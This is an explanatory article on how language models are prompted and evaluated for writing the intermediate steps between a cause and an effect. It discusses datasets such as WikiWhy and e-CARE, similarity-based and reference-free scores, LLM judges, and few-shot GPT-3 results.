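# Eliciting intermediate causal reasoning steps in language models

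## What does it mean to ask a language model for the steps between a cause and an effect?

Causal explanation generation is a task in natural language processing. A language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is given a cause-effect pair, which is two statements where the first is treated as the cause of the second. The model then writes intermediate steps that help show how the first leads to the second. For example, given that a country uses coal power and that its people lost over a million working days in a year, a model might write that burning coal pollutes the air and that dirty air makes people too ill to work.

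Researchers use the task mainly as a test of reasoning. It took its present form when Ho, Sharma and colleagues published *WikiWhy* (2022), a collection of more than 9,000 cause-effect pairs with human-written explanations. They tested two OpenAI models on it. They gave GPT-3 a few solved examples to follow, and they trained GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, further on the collection itself. Much of the later research concerns the difference between these two methods.

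Here the model is given a causal claim and asked to explain how the cause leads to the effect. Inferring causes from statistics is a different problem, in which a researcher has measurements of, say, emissions and sick leave and wants to find out whether one drives the other and how strongly.

### Prompts, training and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model predicts real text well. The text a user enters is called the prompt.

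Besides stating the task, a prompt can include exemplars, which are solved examples placed before the case to be solved. The model tends to continue the pattern they set. Prompting with a few exemplars is called few-shot prompting, and prompting with only an instruction is called zero-shot prompting. Neither method changes the model's weights. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability in this way, through how they prompt it or sample from it.

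Fine-tuning changes the weights of an already trained model by training it further on examples of one task, in this case cause-effect pairs with their explanations. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it doesn't need finished answers for the model to copy. Instead, the model produces attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes attempts like the better-rated ones more probable.

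A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. In arithmetic, this reasoning leads to an answer that anyone can check. In causal explanation, the question already gives the cause and the effect, and the steps between them are the answer. Someone has to judge those steps directly, because there is no separate final answer whose correctness would support them.

The software also needs a rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A number called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours more probable tokens by making each probability p proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that after the words "Air pollution causes" a model gives "sickness" a probability of 0.8 and "haze" 0.2. At T = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the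 software squares both and rescales them to sum to 1, giving about 0.94 and 0.06. As T approaches zero, the draw approaches greedy decoding. Ho and colleagues ran both of their models with greedy decoding and at a temperature of 1.

### Knowing that and knowing how

An ordinary why-question leaves out the steps between a cause and its effect. Ho and colleagues illustrate this by asking why rainfall is declining in the basin of the Tigris and Euphrates. A model can answer "because of climate change" by repeating a claim from its training text. To answer a follow-up question about how climate change reduces rainfall there, it needs more than that claim contains. Ho and colleagues say that a model "knows" the relation if it gives the first answer and "understands" it if it can give the second.

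They also wanted the model to write its own explanation, whereas earlier tests often let models choose one from a list. A student can pick the right option for the wrong reason, and psychologists distinguish recognising an answer from recalling it unaided.

The distinction between knowing and understanding is useful, though it probably matters less than the two words suggest. News articles and schoolbooks often say that coal smoke pollutes the air and that polluted air kills people. A model could recall this whole sequence as easily as the cause and effect alone, and a reader could not tell from the output alone whether the model had recalled the steps or worked them out.

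There is also no natural place to stop, because each step is itself a causal claim that can be explained by further steps. To explain why air pollution causes early death, one could cite fine particles in the lungs, then inflammation, then the chemistry of cells. Ho and colleagues accept this and attribute it to the layered nature of human understanding. In practice, people stop where they expect their reader to stop asking, so the right number of steps depends on the reader as much as on the cause and the effect.

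### The notation, and how strictly to read it

Ho and colleagues write C for the cause, E for the effect and X for the explanation, which is a list of sentences S₁ to Sₖ. The sentences must satisfy

C ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ ⊢ E

where ∧ means "and" and ⊢ means "entails": whoever accepts everything on the left is logically bound to accept E. Around this they define three tasks. In the first the model gets only the question why E is the case and has to find C. In the second it gets both C and E and writes X. In the third it gets the question alone and has to supply both the cause and the explanation. The second task isolates the steps, since a model cannot go wrong there by starting from the wrong cause.

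One of their entries, lightly reworded, runs as follows.

- C: the use of coal power in Turkey
- S₁: Burning coal leads to air pollution.
- S₂: Air pollution causes illness and early death.
- S₃: Sick and dead people cannot work.
- E: Turkey's population lost 1.4 million working days in 2019.

Most readers would accept this as an explanation, but it has several gaps as a proof. C and the three steps don't establish how many people fell ill or whether they had jobs to miss; children and pensioners lose no working days. The steps also don't produce the figure of 1.4 million, which matches an estimate by the Health and Environment Alliance (HEAL), a group that campaigns for an end to coal power. HEAL's *Chronic Coal Pollution Turkey* (2021) estimates the health burden of the 28 large coal plants that operated in Turkey in 2019. Daily Sabah (2021), a Turkish newspaper, reported the result as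 1.4 million lost working days, and Balkan Green Energy News' *Coal pollution in Turkey brings annual health costs* gave a more exact figure of 1.48 million.

An earlier calculation, by HEAL (2015), had arrived at 637,643 lost working days a year. The three steps fit that figure exactly as well as they fit the later one, so they entail neither. Estimating an effect and explaining it are separate jobs. HEAL's studies put a size on the harm, while the steps describe a route by which the harm comes about, whatever its size. (As worded, E even reads like a total for sick leave of every kind.)

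People often leave gaps like these when they write explanations. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) sampled 100 examples from each of three well-known collections of human-written explanations, two for multiple-choice questions and one for pairs of sentences where the second follows from the first. They translated examples into formal logic and checked whether the conclusion followed. On average, the conclusion did not follow in about 58% of cases. In 26% of all cases, the argument lacked only a premise that any reader would grant. Another 11% contained an identifiable error, such as confusing "some" with "all", and in the remaining 20% or so the annotators could find no argument to repair.

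In one of their examples, the question is which trait of bean plants does not change with the environment, and the right answer is seed type. The explanation is that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. The conclusion follows only if we add that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, and that whatever a change in the environment affects, the environment affects. The second premise is so obvious that no teacher would write it down. The exact percentages call for some caution, because two annotators chose the same category only about 72% of the time, and the three collections do not consist of causal explanations like those in WikiWhy. Even so, the coal entry would at best count as an argument that lacks a premise.

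Entailment is too lenient as well as too strict. For example, the single step "If Turkey uses coal power, it will lose 1.4 million working days" entails E when combined with C, but it explains nothing. The problem occurs in real data. About 22% of the explanations that Valentino and colleagues examined were valid but contained premises the argument did not need, and some of these just repeated the conclusion. To avoid this problem, Ho and colleagues told their writers not to merely restate that the cause leads to the effect.

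The formula therefore works better as an ideal than as a test. On a more usable reading, C and the steps, together with what an ordinary reader already knows, should make E expected, and the steps should add information that C and E don't already contain. This reading is vaguer, and anyone who wants to score explanations has to accept that.

### Chains and rationale sets

The coal entry describes a causal chain, a sequence of events in which each event is supposed to cause the next. Power stations burn coal, the air gets dirty, people fall ill or die, and work goes undone.

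Another WikiWhy entry, on the Eagles' song *Hotel California*, is structured differently. The cause is that the song was longer than what radio stations generally played, and the effect is that Don Felder, the band's guitarist, had doubts about it. The explanation consists of three statements: most songs last three or four minutes, this one lasts over six, and listeners would not want to hear one song on the radio for that long. None of these statements causes the next. They form a rationale set, a group of statements in no fixed order that, together with the cause, make the effect expected. The first two only spell out the cause. The third explains Felder's doubts, but the reader still has to infer that a musician wants his record played on the radio.

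Shuffling the sentences is a rough way to tell the two apart. The *Hotel California* statements read equally well in any order, but the coal steps become hard to follow because each one starts where the previous one ended.

The order of premises doesn't matter logically, so Ho and colleagues treat the rationale set as the general case to which every other structure can be reduced. They keep the chain as a separate structure because their way of collecting explanations encouraged people to go step by step. They decided against tree-shaped explanations, in which statements combine into partial conclusions that then combine further, because trees read less naturally and are harder to collect from crowd workers in large numbers.

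What counts as a mistake differs between a chain and a rationale set. A chain is incomplete if it omits a middle event, and it makes no sense if its events are in the wrong order. A rationale set may still be adequate without one of its statements, as the one about *Hotel California* would be without its first. Chains matter most where the effect is remote from the cause, as it often is in arguments over climate policy.

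### Where the human explanations come from

WikiWhy began with the English Wikipedia's "Good Articles", which have passed a review for criteria including verifiability and neutrality. The team searched them for passages containing one of seven causal connectives, such as "because", "due to" and "resulted in". They left out "since" and "as", which are very common but often not causal.

Workers on the crowd-work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk did the rest in two stages. In the first, a worker picked out the cause and the effect from a passage and turned them into a why-question, adding names, dates and places until the question made sense on its own. For example, "Why was the river diverted?" needed more detail because it doesn't identify the river. In the second stage, workers explained how the cause led to the effect, typing each step into a separate box, with the original passage in view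 and a link to the full article. Undergraduate students then reviewed some of the entries, which became the development and test sets. The training set, which has 7,397 entries, relies on workers the team had approved beforehand.

WikiWhy has 9,406 entries over 11 topics, with by far the most in the natural sciences and very few in mathematics. Its explanations average 1.51 sentences, and only 36% have two steps or more. If the other 64% have a single sentence each, the longer ones average about 2.4, so the coal entry, with three, is well above average. The instructions may have contributed to this brevity, since an example shown to workers came with the remark that most explanations are fairly short, at one or two entries. A one-sentence explanation can name at most one intermediate step between cause and effect, so a model that does well on WikiWhy has mostly shown that it can supply one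 missing step, not that it can lay out a long chain.

Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) point out in *CommonWhy* that a model can copy or paraphrase the answers to most WikiWhy questions from Wikipedia, so a good score may reflect memory. This criticism applies most to the question-answering task, where the model has to find the cause C, because the search for connectives guaranteed that C appeared next to E in the article. It applies less to the steps, since workers wrote those themselves, although they could open the article with one click.

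For *e-CARE*, Du, Ding and colleagues (2022) collected the explanations before the causes and effects. They filtered an existing stock of general statements about the world down to 19,746, then asked annotators to invent a cause and an effect whose connection a given statement would explain. In one pair based on "Copper is a good thermal conductor", Tom holds a copper block over a fire and burns his fingers. In another, a computer sheds heat badly, so its designers put copper tubes into it. The finished collection has 21,324 questions and 13,048 distinct explanations. Each question offers a right and a wrong candidate for the missing cause or effect, so e-CARE can also serve as a multiple-choice test.

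An explanation in e-CARE is always one general sentence. The filter removed statements that contained connectives or ran to more than 20 words, which nearly rules out a chain. The sentence about copper supports the inference from fire to burnt fingers but names no event in between, such as heat travelling through the block to the hand. It is closer to a rationale set with one member. Volunteers who checked 200 of the explanations found 89.5% valid on average. Du and colleagues say they aimed for plausible explanations and do not assume them to be exhaustive or self-sufficient, which matches the looser reading of the WikiWhy formula.

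Two other datasets also consist of why-questions, but neither requires intermediate steps in the answers. The older one, *TellMeWhy* (Lal, Mooney and colleagues, 2021), has 30,519 questions about what characters do in short stories, most of them five sentences long, with answers from three people for each question. In one story, a man named Cam brings home an unsliced pizza, cannot find his pizza cutter and uses a chef's knife. One question is why Cam ordered a pizza, and the answer is that he was hungry, which the story never mentions. For about 29% of the questions, at least two of the three annotators found no explicit answer in the text. Answering these questions takes everyday knowledge, as the WikiWhy explanations do, but the answers give only a motive, in seven or eight words on average, and do not explain how it led to the action.

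CommonWhy, from 2026, also has the model look for a cause. Its 15,000 questions concern people, places and events in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Toroghi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 propose commonsense rules based on the pattern of existing ones, kept those that two human reviewers both accepted, and filled in the names from Wikidata. One question is why the German politician Katarina Barley would not need a visa to travel to the United Kingdom. The underlying formula resembles the one in WikiWhy, with a cause, some facts and a general rule that together imply the effect. But WikiWhy provides the cause and has the model write the connecting statements, while CommonWhy stores the connecting facts and the rule and has the model find the cause.

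Toroghi and colleagues report their best result, about 68% correct, for OpenAI's o3, with another language model as the judge. GPT-5.1 reached between 57% and 60%. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

CommonWhy's practice of accepting several right answers to the same question is of more lasting use. It accepts any of three reasons why Barley would need no visa: German citizens do not need one, she has diplomatic status, or she is also a British citizen. Explanations can vary even when the cause is fixed. Someone could explain how Turkish coal leads to lost working days by describing parents who stay at home with sick children, without mentioning early death. WikiWhy, however, has only one human-written explanation for each pair of cause and effect.

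## How can one tell whether an explanation is good?

The easiest way to grade an explanation is to have software compare it with one that a person wrote. But other explanations may be just as good, so a low score may mean only that the model's explanation is different. Researchers have therefore also collected human ratings, devised a score that needs no reference explanation, and had other language models grade explanations. For software bugs, they have checked whether an explanation helps to fix the bug.

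### Matching sentences with a reference

Standard tools for comparing texts count shared words and short phrases, and they work badly on explanations. ROUGE-2, for instance, counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. When Ho and colleagues applied it to WikiWhy, the fine-tuned GPT-2 and the prompted GPT-3 both scored 0.057. Another measure, which compares texts sentence by sentence, put GPT-2 ahead. Human raters, however, accepted 10% of the explanations from that GPT-2 run and 48% from the GPT-3 run.

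Ho and colleagues therefore built a four-step measure that treats each sentence as one idea and looks for the same ideas in both texts.

1. Split the model's explanation (the prediction) and the reference explanation into sentences.
2. Compute a similarity score for every pair of one predicted and one reference sentence.
3. Count a pair as a match if its score exceeds 0.64.
4. Compute precision, which is the share of predicted sentences that match some reference sentence, and recall, which is the share of reference sentences that some predicted sentence matches.

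Precision falls when the model adds things the reference lacks, and recall falls when the model leaves things out. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is low whenever either of the two is low. To score a whole test set, Ho and colleagues sum the counts over all entries before dividing.

The similarity score in step 2 is BERTScore. It uses a language model, here a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence and averages the similarities. "Plants release soot" and "power stations give off smoke" can therefore score as similar even though they share no words. To set the threshold, Ho and colleagues looked through examples for the point where real similarity gave way to accidental similarity, then adjusted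 the threshold to fit human ratings.

Take the coal entry, whose reference has the steps S₁ (burning coal pollutes the air), S₂ (air pollution causes illness and early death) and S₃ (sick and dead people cannot work). Suppose a model writes:

- P₁: Coal plants fill the air with smoke.
- P₂: People who breathe that air fall ill, and some die young.
- P₃: Workers who are ill stay at home.

The similarity scores might look like this (both the prediction and the numbers are invented):

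| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **0.78** | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| P₂ | 0.52 | **0.74** | 0.58 |
| P₃ | 0.30 | 0.57 | **0.71** |

Three pairs exceed 0.64. Every predicted sentence has a match and so does every reference sentence, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1.

This unordered score would still be 1 if the model had written its sentences in any other order. To compute the ordered score, the software labels each predicted sentence with the number of the reference sentence it matches, which gives 1, 2, 3 for the prediction above. It then finds the longest common subsequence, the longest series of labels that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The length of this subsequence replaces the number of matches in both precision and recall. Here the length is 3, so ordered F1 is also 1.

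If the first two sentences are swapped, the model mentions people breathing "that air" before it mentions any smoke, and the labels become 2, 1, 3. The longest subsequence that agrees with 1, 2, 3 has length 2 (either 1, 3 or 2, 3), so precision and recall are both 2/3. Ordered F1 therefore drops to 0.67, while unordered F1 is still 1.

The ordered score suits causal chains better than rationale sets, because reordering the statements about *Hotel California* would lower the score without making the explanation worse. The score also depends on how the explanation is divided into sentences. Suppose an annotator had written the whole coal explanation as one sentence, and each of the model's three sentences was similar enough to match it. Unordered F1 would be 1. But the common subsequence could only have length 1, so ordered precision would be 1/3 and ordered F1 would be 0.5, even though no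 step is out of order. Most of WikiWhy's references are that short, so a model can lose a good deal of ordered F1 just by spelling out more steps than the annotator did.

A more serious weakness of a similarity threshold is that it does not separate agreement from contradiction, since sentences about the same subject tend to resemble each other even when they disagree. *LEGO* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a system of five cooperating language models, includes an example about a highway whose opening led to more open crime in an area. According to the reference explanation, the road brought in dangerous people, and the heavier traffic made them hard to police, so they could deal drugs in the open. The model wrote that the road drew traffic away, and that illegal businesses could operate unnoticed with fewer people around. The paper counts both of the model's sentences as matches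 and all three reference sentences as covered, which makes precision and recall perfect. It uses the example to show that two sentences can cover three ideas, but the two explanations contradict each other about what happened to the traffic, which is the mechanism the explanation was supposed to supply.

### How well the scores agree with people

Ho and colleagues tested their measure by showing three undergraduates predictions next to their references. The undergraduates answered yes or no to whether each prediction was similar to its reference and whether it was a valid or correct explanation. Across predictions, the vote totals for similarity and correctness had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Ho and colleagues conclude that similarity to the reference is a useful stand-in for quality.

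I would trust that number more if different people had answered the two questions.

The same raters gave both verdicts and could see the reference each time, and a rater who has just noticed that a prediction resembles the reference will be inclined to call it correct.

The software's measure of similarity is a much weaker guide. Ordered F1, computed for single explanations, had a correlation of 0.35 with the raters' similarity votes, and the other combinations that Ho and colleagues tried did worse. A correlation of 0.35 means that F1 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the votes (0.35 squared). If F1 is related to correctness only through similarity, its correlation with correctness should be near 0.35 × 0.82, or 0.29. Even 0.35 may be slightly too high, since Ho and colleagues had used correlations with human ratings to tune the threshold.

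A weak relation for single explanations need not matter much when comparing two models, because random errors cancel out over many cases. But results from He and colleagues suggest that some of the errors are systematic and therefore remain. Ho and colleagues had tested the GPT-3 version text-davinci-002, and He and colleagues gave its successor, text-davinci-003, the same exemplars. Unordered F1 rose from 0.366 to 0.553, but the share of explanations that raters called correct rose only from 66.0% to 67.3%. Between GPT-2 and text-davinci-002, that share had risen by 56 percentage points with a smaller gain in F1.

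Ordered F1 also rose, from 0.329 to about 0.485. (He et al. report 0.435, but that is lower than both their precision and their recall, which is impossible for an F1 score.) Perhaps text-davinci-003 simply wrote more like the annotators. A change in style can bring many sentences over the threshold without improving the explanations.

### What human raters assess

Ho and colleagues gave their raters four yes-or-no criteria and one comparison, and He and colleagues adopted them.

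- **Correctness:** the explanation is complete and satisfying.
- **Concision:** it contains everything it needs and nothing more.
- **Fluency:** the writing has no mechanical mistakes.
- **Validity:** it makes logical sense and contains nothing untrue, whether or not it explains the effect.
- **Win, tie or lose:** the rater prefers the model's explanation, has no preference, or prefers the reference.

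An explanation can easily be valid without being correct. "Coal is a fossil fuel, and power stations burn it" is valid, fluent and free of padding, but it does not explain the lost working days. Correctness is the most important criterion and also the vaguest, because raters have to decide for themselves how many steps make an explanation complete.

A single overall grade would hide cases where explanations become more correct but less concise. He and colleagues' raters accepted 71.3% of the explanations from gpt-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model, as correct but only 52.6% as concise, compared with 70.0% for text-davinci-003.

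The comparison with the reference picks up differences that the yes-or-no criteria miss. From text-davinci-002 to 003, the share of wins rose from 8% to 16.6% and losses fell from 58% to 48%, so raters apparently saw some improvement. The comparison also lets a model beat the reference, whereas F1 penalizes an explanation for differing from the annotator's even when it is better. He and colleagues shuffled the two texts and hid which was which. Their three raters agreed well, with kappa values between 0.76 and 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

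All of these percentages come from samples of 50 entries per model. For a rate of 66%, the usual 95% margin of error at that size is about 13 points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 53% and 79%. Using three raters doesn't make the sample equivalent to 150 entries, because their ratings of the same explanation are not independent. The margin is wider for a difference between two models, so the observed gain of 1.3 points from text-davinci-002 to 003 is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 20.

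The two figures also came from different panels, since He and colleagues took the numbers for text-davinci-002 from the earlier paper. If both panels counted single votes, the figures differ by two votes out of 150. The ratings did diverge from F1, so nobody could have worked out the change in rated correctness from the change in F1, but this doesn't show that quality stayed the same.

### Scoring without a reference

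Du and colleagues wanted a score for e-CARE that would measure directly whether an explanation explains. Their idea is that learning why a cause leads to an effect should make the causal claim more believable. They start from causal strength, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how plausible it is that C causes E. For a true causal claim the estimate should ideally be 1, and a good explanation should push it upwards. The causal explanation quality score, or CEQ, is the size of that push:

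CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)

Here cs(C, E) is the estimated strength without the explanation X. To get the strength with the explanation, the software attaches X to the cause, then to the effect, and keeps the higher result:

cs(C, E | X) = max[cs(C + X, E), cs(C, E + X)]

Everything now depends on the estimate of causal strength. Du and colleagues use a method that adds up the strengths of all word pairs, with one word from the cause and one from the effect, and divides by the total number of words in both. The strength of a pair is

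cs(w, v) = Count(w, v) / (Count(w) × Count(v)^0.66)

where the counts come from a large collection of text. A pair is strong if the two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. In the example of the copper block, "thermal" in the explanation might go strongly with "burnt" in the effect and so raise the total.

This is far from the original idea. The method ignores word order and grammar, so "Copper is a poor thermal conductor" would score nearly the same as the true statement. Length alone can also raise the score. Suppose the cause and effect have ten words each and every pair has the same strength s. There are 100 pairs and 20 words, so the causal strength is 5s. If an explanation adds ten more words of the same kind to the cause, there are 200 pairs and 30 words, and the causal strength rises to about 6.7s. The explanation's CEQ is then about 1.7s,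 although its words are no more closely tied to the effect than the words already in the cause.

An example from Du and colleagues shows that CEQ can give a poor explanation a high score. A man has a bacterial infection, and the doctor raises the level of lysozyme in his body. The human explanation is that lysozyme destroys the cell walls of bacteria. A fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote that lysozyme is a chemical that one species of bacterium produces to kill bacteria. This is a strange account of a substance that the human body makes, but its CEQ of 0.193 is above the average of 0.144 for human-written explanations. CEQ worked better in an example about cancer, where it gave 0.012 to a sentence that called vitamin C an amino acid and never connected it with cancer.

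CEQ still beat the older measures when Du and colleagues compared all of them with human verdicts. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.247, while BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both count overlap with the reference, were practically at zero (0.032 and 0.021). The advantage is real but small, because CEQ accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the verdicts. The reported significance levels imply a sample of around 100 explanations, so CEQ's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.42.

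CEQ values from different papers are also hard to compare. Du and colleagues report 0.144 for human-written explanations, while He and colleagues report 0.038. Even within Du and colleagues' paper, the same GPT-2 model has a CEQ of 0.105 in one table and 0.035 in another. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models infer explanations, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has the highest CEQ of eleven models, at 0.071. That is nearly twice the human value in He and colleagues' paper but about half the one in Du and colleagues'.

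### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives an explanation and grading instructions, then returns a verdict. It costs far less than a panel of raters, and unlike a similarity score, its verdict can reflect the claims in the explanation. The verdict depends heavily on the instructions, as two projects from 2026 show. Both used e-CARE, and Moein Salimi of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran was the first author of both.

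For the survey, Salimi and colleagues gave the judge the cause, the effect and the model's explanation, but no reference. They told it to accept any plausible general principle, property, mechanism or condition that makes the causal relation understandable, and to reject explanations that were irrelevant, false, too vague or mere restatements of the cause and effect. They also told it to assess the explanation itself rather than how well it matched any reference wording.

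The other project, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge and showed it the reference explanation. The judge checked whether the tested model's explanation was the same as the reference. Paraphrases and differences in detail did not matter, but an answer that named a different cause scored 0, and there was no partial credit.

In the earlier example of Tom's burnt fingers, suppose the reference is "Copper is a good thermal conductor" and a model writes that hot metal burns the skin that touches it. A judge following the survey's instructions could well accept this answer, but a judge following AbductionBench's would probably have to reject it because it has nothing to do with conduction.

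In the survey, the share of accepted explanations ranged from 79.6% for a model with 3 billion weights to 95.6% for GPT-4o, and averaged about 90% over the eleven models. In AbductionBench, the average was 47.5%. Besides using different judges, the two projects tested different models with different prompts, and AbductionBench used only 50 e-CARE cases. Still, the gap is more than 40 points, so a figure for "explanation accuracy" means little unless one knows whether the judge saw a reference.

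Neither design is clearly right for causal explanation. AbductionBench uses the same instructions for tasks such as medical diagnosis, where only one answer is correct. In causal explanation, a judge that requires a match with the reference will reject some good answers. The survey's approach avoids this, but its judge must rely on its own knowledge and may accept a plausible falsehood. The survey's approach also separates strong models poorly. Seven of the eleven models scored between 91% and 96%, and with 250 judged explanations each, most of the differences among them are within the margin of error.

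The survey also shows that judges and similarity scores can rank recent models very differently. In one task, models explain an unlikely outcome, such as guests being bored at a barbecue. A judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to those of crowd workers in 84% of cases, the best result by a wide margin. Yet GPT-5.4 ranked second to last of the eleven models by BERTScore, behind the 3-billion-weight model, whose explanations won only 16.5% of their comparisons. If the judge is even roughly right, similarity to human references has become nearly useless for ranking strong models on this task.

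The judge may be wrong, for example because it prefers longer or more polished texts, or texts that sound like its own. Salimi and colleagues' instructions for the task tell the judge not to favour length, detail, fluency, polish or "AI-like style", but it may not follow them. To find out whether the judge is right, researchers need to have people grade a sample of the same explanations and report how often the judge agrees with them. For AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues read random samples of verdicts and revised the instructions where needed, but they acknowledge that they did not evaluate the judge systematically or report complete agreement statistics.

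Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, treat an LLM judge as a measuring instrument that needs calibration. They warn that judges can favour wordy answers or apply criteria inconsistently. The safeguards they list include precise criteria, a separate verdict for each criterion, a random order of presentation, and checks that the judge gives consistent answers. Random order matters when a judge compares two texts, because its choice can depend on which comes first.

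### Explanations that help to fix something

Porbeck and colleagues study causal explanations that someone can use. When a program fails a test, a language model has to explain why. A good explanation gives the causal chain from a mistake in the code, through the wrong program state it causes, to the eventual wrong output. It should also include what would have to change for the failure to disappear. A model can then try to repair the program with and without the explanation, and rerunning the test shows whether each repair worked.

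The study uses 12 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java programs. Porbeck and colleagues translated the programs into Python by hand because the models might have seen the published fixes during training. This precaution seems to have been worthwhile, because without any explanation, gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast repaired 72% to 78% of the Java originals but only 31% to 50% of the translations. Each model wrote explanations from 93 combinations of material, such as the code, the failing test, the error message and extracts of the lines most likely to matter. With repeated runs, this produced about 10,000 explanations.

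Each explanation got one point for each of six criteria:

- It is readable.
- It identifies the right problem.
- It gives a coherent causal chain.
- It suggests concrete next steps.
- It refers to the material provided.
- It is brief.

Porbeck and colleagues checked some of these criteria with simple calculations. For example, an explanation counted as readable if a standard formula put it at or below a US twelfth-grade reading level, and as tied to the material if it named at least two lines or functions. An LLM rated the explanations on the criteria that required judgement, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of people in a user study.

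Higher-scoring explanations were associated with more successful repairs and, for some models, with repairs closer to the smallest change that would fix the bug. Comparing repairs with that smallest change guards against a known problem: a repair can pass the test without really correcting the program. Models given the lowest-scoring explanations sometimes repaired fewer programs than models given none. The code and the failing test improved the explanations most, while large amounts of prose tended to make them vaguer.

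These findings give the six criteria a justification that F1 and CEQ lack, because the scores predict repair success, which is separate from the grading. They do not yet prove that better explanations cause better repairs. A bug that is easy to understand is probably also easy to fix, and with only 12 bugs, a few easy ones could account for much of the pattern. In each run, the same model also wrote the explanation, judged it and attempted the repair. A model that understands a bug well is likely to do all three well, and it may also score its own explanations too generously.

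Testing an explanation by its use could also work in other subjects. Someone who knows that coal smoke makes people ill should expect filters on power station chimneys to reduce sick leave, whereas someone who has only read that coal use leads to lost working days has no reason to. Researchers could ask for such predictions with and without the explanation. This test would suit WikiWhy's natural science entries better than many of its others, because it is hard to think of a prediction that would show whether a model has correctly explained Don Felder's doubts about *Hotel California*.

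## How do a few worked examples in the prompt lead a model to write the missing steps?

Ho and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with four solved examples followed by a new cause-effect pair. The examples were unrelated to the new pair, yet raters accepted about two thirds of the explanations, so the content of the steps must have come from somewhere other than the examples. Later experiments give a fairly good idea of what the examples contribute.

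### Four examples and a new pair

Each worked example has three labelled parts: a cause, an effect and an explanation. In one, the cause is that there was little time to write *Boruto: Naruto the Movie*, and the effect is that Hiroyuki Yamashita felt pressured while writing it. The explanation is that creative work is hard on a strict timetable, that the film had to be both good and on time, and that these two demands stressed Yamashita.

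A model can learn from this example that the explanation follows the label "Explanation", takes a few plain sentences, stays at the level of everyday psychology (it doesn't mention stress hormones), and starts with a general statement before applying it to the case. After four blocks like this, an explanation of similar length and style is a very probable continuation of a fifth cause and effect. But if the fifth pair is about Turkish coal and lost working days, the examples contain nothing about smoke, illness or work, so the model has to get that from its weights.

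The other three exemplars set a rather low standard. One explains that the University of Texas fired Homer P. Rainey, who had liberal views, because if the university is conservative, it wouldn't want liberals working there. It doesn't establish whether the university was conservative. Another gives four reasons for a change in the cost of producing aluminium, including cheaper energy and a favourable exchange rate, but explains only the effect of better technology. The last says that red maple buds are visible from a distance because they are large and reddish. Its explanation adds that red stands out from a distance, then repeats that the buds are visible.

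The four explanations average 1.75 sentences, slightly more than the average of 1.51 across WikiWhy. A model that follows them closely will write one or two sentences, even when the case needs more.

### What GPT-3 wrote

With greedy decoding, raters accepted 66% of GPT-3's explanations as correct, 96% as valid and all of them as fluent. Besides the wins and losses already mentioned (8% and 58%), 36% of the comparisons with the reference were ties. (These shares add up to 102%, so at least one must be slightly off.)

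Raters rejected 34% of GPT-3's explanations as incorrect but only 4% as invalid, so at least 30% were logical and true but didn't properly explain the effect. GPT-3 typically failed by leaving something out. It also sometimes added unnecessary details, often a definition of a person or thing named in the prompt, and raters found only 68% of its explanations concise.

At a temperature of 1, the share of correct explanations fell to 48.1%. Ho and colleagues suggest that explanations depend on a model's most firmly learned assumptions, so unlikely word choices harm them more than they would harm a poem. The 18-point drop has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it proves little on its own. But the fine-tuned GPT-2 also did worse at higher temperatures, and the same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment.

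In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had an older version of GPT-3 explain the right answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. All three raters accepted 46.3% of the explanations from greedy decoding but only 25.1% of those sampled at random. However, when each question had one greedy and four random explanations, all three raters accepted at least one of the five for 79.5% of the questions. Random explanations are worse on average, but several together often include a good one that greedy decoding missed, which someone still has to pick out.

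### When GPT-3 had to find the cause

Ho and colleagues also gave GPT-3 only the why-question, so that it had to supply both the cause and the explanation. Raters accepted 14% of these explanations. In a second version, a search program looked for the relevant Wikipedia passage, a separate reading model extracted the cause from it, and GPT-3 wrote only the explanation. This raised the share to 38.7%.

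Most of the difference probably comes from finding the cause. Suppose an explanation can be correct only if its cause is right, and GPT-3 explains a right cause equally well wherever it came from. Then GPT-3 found the right cause about 21% of the time on its own (0.14 / 0.66), while the search and reading programs found it about 59% of the time (0.387 / 0.66). These are rough estimates from small samples. As expected, searching helps, because the article states the cause right next to the effect. The search program ranked the right passage first for 81% of questions.

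Raters still called 72% of the explanations from the question-only version valid. An explanation can be valid without fitting the cause in the dataset. For example, a model asked why Turkey lost 1.4 million working days in 2019 might answer that a wave of flu made people ill, so they stayed at home. (This answer is invented.) Every step makes sense, but the explanation doesn't involve coal, the cause in the dataset.

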